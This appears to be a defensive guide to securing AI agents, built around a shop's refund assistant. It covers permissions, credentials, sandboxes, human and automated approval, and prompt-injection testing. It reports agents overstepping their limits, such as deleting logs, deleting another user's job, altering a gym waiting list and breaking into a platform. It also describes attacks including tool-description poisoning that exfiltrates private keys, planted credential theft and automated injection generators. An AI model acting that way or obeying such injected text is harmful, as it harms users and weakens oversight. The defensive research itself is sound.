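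Willison would like to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that auto mode might miss, in which the instructions for a software package include a step for the agent to run a second package before testing the first. Such steps are normal, but the second package steals the user's data.

A programming agent has to do thousands of different things, so a strong model with classifiers may be the only practical choice. The shop's assistant does about ten things, and a few lines of code can set the refund amount correctly every time. The shop would gain little by leaving that decision to a model, even one highly resistant to prompt injection.

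### False content

None of these designs can determine whether a statement is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent still makes exactly the tool calls the user asked for, no policy blocks them, and the colleague receives an empty summary.

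The attack on RANDORI through the altered bill was of this kind. CaMeL's developers reported that the same attack succeeded in their own tests, and treated it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a general limit of information-flow control. The labels record where the text came from, and the user has asked the agent to act on text from that source. A stricter policy could block the payment, but it would also block payment of every honest bill.

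Even so, a well-designed agent takes away most of the attacker's options. One email can make an ordinary agent take any action its tools allow, but with a well-designed agent the attacker can only tell a lie that fits a task the agent was already going to do. Companies have long experience with that kind of fraud. For example, a company that pays bills can compare the account number with the one it used last time.

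In the rebuilt assistant, the order database shows the purchase, price and delivery, but not whether the kettle is cracked. A customer who lies about that can still get 39 euros, as they could on the old refund page. If too many people do this, the shop can ask for the kettle back before refunding the customer.

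## What should an agent be permitted to do, and who approves it?

An agent should have only the permissions its job requires, and ordinary software should enforce those limits regardless of what the model outputs. A person should approve the few actions that could do serious harm or that can't be undone. Asking people to approve everything works badly, because they soon stop reading the requests.

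The rebuilt refund assistant is easy to limit because its model only chooses from a short list. Many agents need more freedom, such as a programming agent that runs commands nobody could have listed in advance. Data-flow designs such as CaMeL restrict what hostile text can make an agent do, but someone still has to decide which tools the agent has, how much it can spend and when it needs approval.

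### Why a system prompt is not a permission

A permission is a rule that software checks before it pays a refund. The shop could also write in its system prompt that the assistant must never refund more than the customer paid, and the model would nearly always comply. But the payment service never receives the system prompt. If the assistant's account can refund any amount and the model outputs a request for 239 euros, the service will pay it even if the customer paid less.

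In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute and quotes its central rule, "The model is never the control." An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that the person it works for can't open through the normal application.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from CISA and five other agencies, gives the example of an organisation that grants an agent write access to whole file systems so that it can install updates. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. An instruction in the system prompt might have prevented this, but removing the agent's access to the logs certainly would have.

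Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them, so their boundaries have to hold then too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a user who asked a programming agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

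### Which tools exist

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the shop's order software can also change addresses and delete records, the developers can leave those functions out of the assistant's tools.

They also need to check that they haven't added a tool by accident. Microsoft (2026) found such a mistake in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The framework could run code in an isolated container in the cloud, and a helper function copied files from there to the computer that ran the agent. A programmer had marked this function as a tool for the model. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write a malicious program in the container and copy it to the computer, where it would run the next time someone signed in. Microsoft removed the mark and added a check on where the function can save files. Teams can catch this kind of mistake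 by comparing the tools the model receives with the tools they meant to provide.

Tools from other companies can carry prompt injections in their descriptions. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server offers tools and describes each one in plain language. Those descriptions go into the model's context.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. The researchers built a tool that supposedly added two numbers, but its description also contained a hidden instruction to read the user's private keys and pass them along with the numbers. Cursor, a popular programming agent, followed the instruction. It asked the user to confirm the call first, but the confirmation window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see that it included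 the keys.

In a second experiment, the attack worked without the agent using the malicious tool. According to that tool's description, the email tool, which came from a different and trustworthy server, had to send every message to the attacker's address. Cursor sent messages there even when the user had named another recipient. A server can also supply a harmless description and change it after the user has approved the tool.

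Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool descriptions, separating servers from each other, and pinning, which means storing a hash of each approved description and rejecting any other version. Pinning a description doesn't prevent changes to the code behind it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, points out that a company can inspect a tool that runs on its own computers and keep that version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time. Anthropic advises treating remote tools as untrusted unless someone reviews them continually, and trying them on fake data first. The shop can avoid most of this by writing its few tools itself.

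### Whose identity the agent acts under

Each tool call to the order database or the payment service runs under some account, and the quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a person's own password or key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post, warns that this has become common and destroys accountability, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that runs it.

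A separate identity doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. The assistant serves every customer, so its account may have access to every order. For each call, the software therefore has to check two sets of rights:

permitted actions = what the agent may do ∩ what this customer may do

The first set matters because, as AWS notes in its development guidance, a user's rights may include exporting or deleting large amounts of data. An agent that drafts a staff member's emails does not need those rights, even if the staff member occasionally may. The second set stops the assistant from showing Anna someone else's order.

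Refunds don't fit the formula, because customers aren't allowed to issue them. The assistant needs its own permission to issue refunds, but only for the logged-in customer's orders. Developers should keep such exceptions rare and narrow, because each one gives the assistant a power that its users lack.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to show companies how to manage agents' identities with existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action, and how to link that action to the person who approved it. The standards under consideration include OAuth 2.0,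 which lets one program use another with limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs an identity that others can verify.

The project would focus on agents inside companies and leave out retrieval pipelines and agents from untrusted outside sources. The planned guidance would offer a shop little help if a customer's own shopping agent wrote to demand a refund. NIST concedes in a later post that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from its owner, especially if the owner has given it a password.

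The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk by one of the paper's co-authors. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page now has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, and the centre takes further feedback as it publishes more. In November 2026 the demonstration project was still only planned, so companies have no finished practice guide to follow.

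### What its credentials allow, and for how long

A credential is the password, key or token that a program presents to use a service. Many developers give agents a fixed key that works for months and gives access to everything the service offers. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

A better credential lasts for minutes, works with one service and covers only the task. When Anna logs in to complain about her kettle, the shop's software can issue a token that gives read access to her orders and expires after 15 minutes. Some extensions to OAuth 2.0 allow finer limits, and another ties the token to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

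The model shouldn't receive the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes how the online version of Claude Code avoids this when saving work to the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent has only a limited credential for a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy checks that the agent is changing the permitted branch of the code, then adds the real GitHub token. An injected instruction to reveal that token fails because the agent has never had it.

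Software should also check permissions on every call. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company, gives it broad access and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can keep using the permissions approved at start-up, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

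AWS warns that people misunderstand complicated permission rules or work around them. For a small team, one clear rule per tool that everyone can read is probably safer than many detailed rules that only their author understands.

### Checks on arguments and spending

The next limit applies to a call's arguments, the values that the model fills in, such as an order number. Microsoft found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, in how it handled these values. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent searched for hotels, and the framework inserted the city name from the model's output into a line of Python code and ran it. An attacker who could influence the city name could run commands on the agent's computer. The framework's developers had tried to block dangerous terms, but Python has too many ways to express the same thing. The repaired version accepts only a short list of safe operations.

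This mistake also causes SQL injection, and the remedy is the same. The tool should treat the value only as data. Microsoft advises developers to assume that an attacker wrote every argument the model can influence. For a refund, the code should check that the order exists, belongs to this customer and has arrived, and that the amount is no higher than the price paid minus any earlier refund.

Calls that each pass these checks can still add up to a ruinous total, so the payment software also needs limits over time. If the shop caps refunds made without staff approval at 1,000 euros a day, an attacker who finds a trick on Friday evening can take at most 4,000 euros (four daily caps) by Monday evening, even if nobody looks at the accounts all weekend. A lesser problem is that the attacker can use up the cap and make honest customers wait, so requests above it should go to staff instead of failing.

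Limiting the number of tool calls also protects against malfunction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that keep handing an unclear task back and forth until they exhaust the system's resources. A limit of 20 tool calls per ticket would end such a loop within seconds.

### Sandboxes and network limits

An agent that runs code needs a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts which files and network connections a program can use. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

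How strong an agent's sandbox should be depends partly on how well its user can judge commands. A developer can often tell what a command will do, so Claude Code runs in a fairly light sandbox and asks for permission to go beyond it. Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can't be expected to judge commands, so it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

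According to Anthropic, standard sandbox software has held up well, and most of the failures were in the parts the company built around it. For example, Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run commands before the user answered. Customers also disliked that isolation stopped their security software from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine.

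Network limits matter most when an instruction looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no basis for flagging this, because the user had entered the instruction. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

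An agent restricted to a list of permitted sites can still use any function those sites offer. After the Cowork leak through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests with the current session's token. NIST, NSA and CISA advise sending any permitted traffic from highly capable agents through a monitored gateway, and assuming that these agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

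The shop's assistant runs no code, so it doesn't need an elaborate sandbox. Its server needs connections to the model, the databases, the payment service and the email service, and a firewall can block the rest. The firewall would not stop a link or image in a reply from leaking data, because the customer's browser makes the request.

### How carefully people approve

If a call passes all these checks, the software can still ask a person to approve it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, accepted 93% of such requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

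Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through the session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

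The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so the figure may be too low for people protecting their own work. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) were more attentive. Those who approved actions one at a time rejected 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, but still accepted 40%. The two studies used different actions and settings, which probably matter a great deal.

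In the same study's initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Users often give up on deciding at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Approval can go wrong because of fatigue or poor information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had given the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script doesn't show what the script contains. The reports show how approval goes wrong, but because they all involve damage, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

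Sometimes an approver can't judge an action without knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents that work in many steps. A request to email a file to a supplier looks harmless unless the approver knows that the agent copied the customer list into that file ten minutes earlier.

### Fewer and better requests

Sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm outside the sandbox. Anthropic didn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who gets five requests can protect a system better than one who gets three hundred. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not tests on people, but they agree with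 the fall from 17% to 5%.

People also seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual requests. Many who rejected a plan probably wanted a different solution, so the difference isn't purely about security, but it does suggest that users read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and file changes come with the most informative displays, while most requests in real products show only a one-line command.

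*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a request could also indicate whether the action is reversible. It notes that agents tend to look for a different route after a refusal. If the user objected to the purpose and not just to the command, the agent may repeat the same mistake in another form.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends approvers who have the expertise to judge the action, change tasks regularly, and do not benefit from the action themselves. For example, a support worker with a target for closed tickets has a reason to approve every refund.

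### Automated approval

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, to make it harder for the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reviews them. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

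In tests from March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it is hard to tell whether a request to "clean up" some work includes deleting the history.

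Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, which makes this comparison weaker evidence than the experiment.

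### The case for autonomy and the case for approval

These figures strongly support more autonomy. A person who clicks "approve" 97 times out of 100 adds delay and little safety, and the company may drop better protection because it believes someone is checking. Constant requests also drive users to switch off the checks. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies finish about 25% more code changes, though some of that difference may be because keener users adopt it sooner.

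The case for human approval is strongest for high-stakes actions. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in six does not adequately protect a company's main database. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the classifier can use it against every customer, whereas human approvers differ from one another. A person can also phone the customer or look at a photograph, and can be held accountable for the decision. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to keep human approval for high-impact actions. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to running systems.

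The evidence against human approval comes from people who face dozens of routine requests in the middle of other work, so it has little bearing on a finance employee who considers eight large refunds a day with the order history on the screen. A team should first use code to make most actions harmless, then let those run without approval and reserve human review for the rest. A classifier is most useful for actions that are too varied for fixed rules and too frequent for people to review.

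### Logging and undo

A log can reveal what the other limits missed, but only if it records more than the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves records that appear legitimate. Each entry should therefore include the agent, the customer it acted for, the text that went into the model, the call's arguments, the rule that allowed the call and anyone who approved it. The agent should not have permission to change these entries.

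Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the harm from mistakes that nobody prevented. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. With no attacker involved, the assistant booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't reverse. The gym's software could have refused both changes, or at least saved the old list so that the removal could be undone.

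Developers can make many actions reversible. The software can hide a record for 30 days instead of deleting it, and hold a payment until the next morning so staff have time to cancel it. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, so the shop should decide in advance what the assistant may send and to whom.

### The shop's permission table

The table combines these limits for the rebuilt assistant. The amounts are examples, which the shop would set from its own sales and losses.

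| Action | Authority | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | The assistant's own read-only account | Approved articles only | None |
| Search earlier emails | The logged-in customer | That customer's emails from the past year | None |
| Look up an order | The logged-in customer | That customer's orders | None |
| Refund a damaged item | The assistant's own account, for the logged-in customer's order | Price paid minus earlier refunds, to the original card; 50 euros per order and 1,000 euros a day without approval | Staff above either limit |
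| Cancel an order | The logged-in customer | That customer's orders, before dispatch | The customer confirms |
| Send a reply | The assistant's own account | To the address on the customer's account; standard letters and approved links | None |
| Save a note | The assistant's own account | Preferred language and open ticket number, for 90 days | None |
| Pay compensation, change an address or delete a record | None | No such tool | Staff do it themselves |

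The 39-euro refund for the kettle goes through without approval. A claim for a 180-euro coffee machine goes to a member of staff, whose screen should show the order, the photograph the customer sent and any earlier claims by that customer. Code should fetch these from the shop's records, because a summary written by the model could repeat an attacker's text. The approval should apply only to that order and that amount, so that neither can change after approval.

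An attacker may try to wear the staff down by sending 200 large claims in one afternoon. NIST compares this fatigue with a known attack on logins, in which criminals send approval requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. The shop can accept one open claim per order and let the others wait, since a customer who waits a day for 180 euros loses much less than a shop that pays all 200 claims.

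## How are these defences tested before and after release?

A team decides what will count as a pass, then tests its defences by attacking its own product in the ways its threat model predicts. Limits in ordinary code, such as a cap on refunds, should hold in every test. Tests of a model's resistance to injected text can only measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many times they could try.

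### From threat model to test

To turn a threat into a test, the team writes down the attacker's goal, the content they plant, the failure testers would observe and the pass mark. For the shop's inbox, the goal could be to get 200 euros in compensation, and the planted content could be a paragraph about an invented policy below a genuine complaint about a 39-euro kettle. The failure is a payment of any amount other than 39 euros, or to any card except the one the customer paid with, and the pass mark is zero such payments.

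Testers should look for the failure in the product's records, because an agent can send money and then write a friendly reply that doesn't mention it. The shop would run the assistant with a copy of the order database and a dummy payment service, and compare the records before and after each attack.

### Testing limits and testing behaviour

To test a limit, the shop can replace the model with a short script that outputs the worst requests the team can think of. The script asks for 239 euros on order 4471, for a refund on a stranger's order and for a refund of minus 39 euros. It sends the same refund request twice at the same instant, because the software might pay both if it checks each request before recording the other refund. It also asks for 50 euros, which the assistant may pay without approval, and for 50.01 euros, which should require staff approval. Any wrong payment means the code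 has a bug, which the team should fix before release.

Testers can only try the requests they think of, so a colleague should also read the few lines of code behind the limit.

A behaviour test keeps the model in place and counts how often it makes the choice the attacker wants. The team must decide what failure rate is acceptable, based on how much the limits still let the model decide. In the rebuilt assistant, a hijacked model can only pick the wrong request from a list or the wrong order from the customer's own orders, so the shop might accept a failure rate of 1%, but it should not accept that rate from a model that sets the refund amount.

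It helps to record both results for every attack. If the model requests 239 euros and the payment software blocks the request, the shop has lost nothing, but only one of its two defences worked. Recording only that the attack failed would leave this out.

### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures on agents come from simulated tasks in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four environments with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, for example in the body of an email. AgentDojo creates its security cases by pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

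*SecOPD* (2026) lists the cases in version 1.2.1, which has many more for office work.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Office work grew from 38% to 59% of the cases. A defence that works better on office work than on other cases would therefore score higher overall on the newer version without having improved.

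After each run, a small program checks the state of the environment, such as whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
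- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

*SecOPD* does not apply the condition about side effects. It scores the user's task separately from the attack, so one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, the best models completed less than 66% of the user tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a detector checked for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. AgentDojo can control for this by giving the agent each injection task as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. If the agent still can't do the task, a failed attack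 isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

The cases also overlap, since the 629 cases from 2024 reuse the same 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. A model that always refuses to send a security code will pass every case with that goal, so those cases provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are a more serious limit. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to add new attacks for each defence, but Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *AutoPI* that most published success rates still come from fixed sets.

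### The January 2025 hijacking experiment

The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much difference new attacks make. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks better than most.

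The researchers first fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added three missing kinds of attacker goal: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails. They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office-work tasks and measured them on the rest, so that attacks fitted to particular tasks would not skew the result.

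The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. The model is now obsolete, so the 81% does not describe current agents. But both measurements used the same model, and a tester who used only the standard attacks would have reported about a seventh of the success rate that a few skilled people could achieve.

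CAISI also examined five attack goals separately, and the average success rate was 57%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and then demanding a ransom. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious program succeeded often and could do great harm. File theft succeeded less often but would be much more serious than a harmless email. An average weights every goal equally, so a team should report a success rate for each one.

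When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%, because a model's output varies between runs.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails for free has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

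A test with no successful attacks can also mislead. Suppose all of the shop's 300 test attacks fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If all n attacks fail, the upper limit is about 3/n, so the shop would need about 3,000 attacks without a success to show a rate below 0.1%.

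Real attempts are rarely independent, as CAISI's own figures show. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. Even at 10% per attempt, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so some combinations of task and attack must have had a far lower chance of success than the rest.

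Such differences can make the formula either too pessimistic or too optimistic. If half of all attacks work 2% of the time and the other half never work, the average success rate is 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times actually has a 43% chance, while one who knows which half to pick from has an 87% chance.

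If the shop sends ten emails 30 times each, it has run 300 trials but learned little about how the system would handle an eleventh email. The 3/n rule applies only if the test attacks are a fair sample of what attackers will send, which nobody can guarantee.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances with each attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model studies the defender's earlier answers and changes its approach. Its first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, so a team that tested only first messages would have learned almost nothing about a persistent attacker. The shop can limit this advantage by blocking an account after several suspicious emails, as long as opening a new account takes some effort.

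### A public competition

A public competition can attract hundreds of skilled attackers, which helps because few teams can hire such people for every test. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran one for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and the targets included some of those companies' models. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

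*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's action and a language model judged whether the final reply revealed any sign of the attack.

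At least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

These results depend heavily on the denominator. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, but in 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants considered good enough to submit for judging. Against Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

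The attackers had unusual advantages, as they could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause. However, they had only one turn, and a few skilled people achieved a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a complement to fixed tests, because current models increasingly resist known attacks.

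Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A team should therefore collect attacks that have succeeded against strong models. The 95 attacks the researchers published are a poor choice for testing a closed model, because all of them are attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model in the study.

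### Newer test sets

Several newer test sets cover situations that AgentDojo largely leaves out. *AgentDyn* (2026) contains tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores every instruction it finds will fail at legitimate tasks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), 42 of the 60 user tasks leave either the action or one of its details unspecified. The support assistant's job is similar, since "deal with this complaint" does not specify an action.

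CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any outside text, had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn with every model tested, but it also completed none of the user tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive new policies for each environment. CaMeL might complete more tasks if someone wrote those policies. An attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because a product that does nothing also gets a perfect security score.

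An attacker can make an agent call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with a changed value, such as 239 euros instead of 39. *CounterSteer* (2026) points out that public test sets do not measure the second kind of attack separately. In its tests with web pages, these attacks worked 81% to 100% of the time without a defence. None of the defences that act while the model is running fixed this weakness, and only SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model, did. A team that combines results for both kinds of attack could miss its exposure to changed values and lose money.

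*INFUSE* (2026), one of the largest recent studies, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs on 40 long tasks. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and greater capability alone did not make a model resistant. Classifiers built to spot harmful chat were poor at detecting instructions hidden in an agent's environment. Stronger wording in the model's prompt was the most effective single defence, but its effect on usefulness varied between models, so a prompt that helped one model may not suit another.

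Companies that sell protection also publish tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) reports that all eight models tested failed in most of 147 business scenarios. PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Security vendors benefit from high failure rates, and model producers benefit from low ones. Both sides' figures can be accurate, because a rate per scenario is usually much higher than a rate per attempt and each side can choose its scenarios.

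### Covering different techniques

A success rate also doesn't show how many different methods the attackers tried. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any method, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that method, but did not explore it far enough.

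The program AutoPI works through a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, grouped into six classes and divided into 132 variants. For each variant, a language model writes an injection suited to the user's task and the attacker's goal. A second model analyses the failed attempts and suggests changes, and the first tries again. AutoPI needs no training and no access to the target's weights. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, it found at least one working attack for more than 90% of the techniques in AgentDojo's scenarios, while none of the rival programs exceeded 65%.

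Testing against only a few kinds of attack can also lead developers to train a model on only those kinds. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which developers added attacks based on only two templates to a model's training. Attacks of an unfamiliar kind then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. A small team can write 50 attacks for each of the six classes, which gives it 300 attacks that differ in more than their wording.

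### False alarms and lost work

Every security test needs a matching test with legitimate customers to measure false alarms. When attacks are rare, even a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate emails will mostly raise false alarms. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, only about one flagged email in 12 is an attack.

The legitimate emails in the test set should include some that are easy to mistake for attacks, such as those in which customers quote a scam message to ask whether it is genuine, or forward a courier's instructions. If they are all short, polite complaints, the classifier will look better than it is.

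*StepGuard* tests programs that check each tool call before it runs, and measures both the attacks they stop and the tasks that agents still complete. The shop can test its assistant in the same way, by comparing its choices on 300 old tickets with staff decisions. If about 90% match, the margin of error is roughly three or four percentage points, so a one-point difference between two versions could easily be due to chance.

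### Before each release

The team should set its pass marks before it runs the tests, because a 3% failure rate is tempting to accept when the launch date is near. It should also withhold some attacks from the people who write the system prompt, as CAISI held back some tasks. Otherwise they may adjust the prompt until it resists the attacks they know, and learn little about how it handles new ones.

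NIST's PW.8.2 calls for retesting after retraining and when new data sources are added. The shop should also retest after it changes the model, the system prompt, the fine-tuning data, a tool, a classifier or a search setting. Even a minor setting can make a large difference. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, when models summarised 10 log entries, one of them poisoned, the attack worked in 60.4% of runs on average. With 100 entries, the poisoned text still reached the model every time, but the attack worked in at most 1.2% of runs. A developer who shortened the list to save money could therefore make an old attack effective again. Teams should record separately whether the planted text reached the model and whether the model acted on it.

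If several things change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a new failure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. The shop can do the same by testing a new model with the old prompt before changing the prompt.

The team should add every successful attack to its regression tests, which it repeats after each change to check that old problems have not returned. It should run each attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, many failed, though about half or more worked again against the Claude and GPT models. If an attack works half the time, the chance of missing it is 50% with one run but only about 3% with five independent runs.

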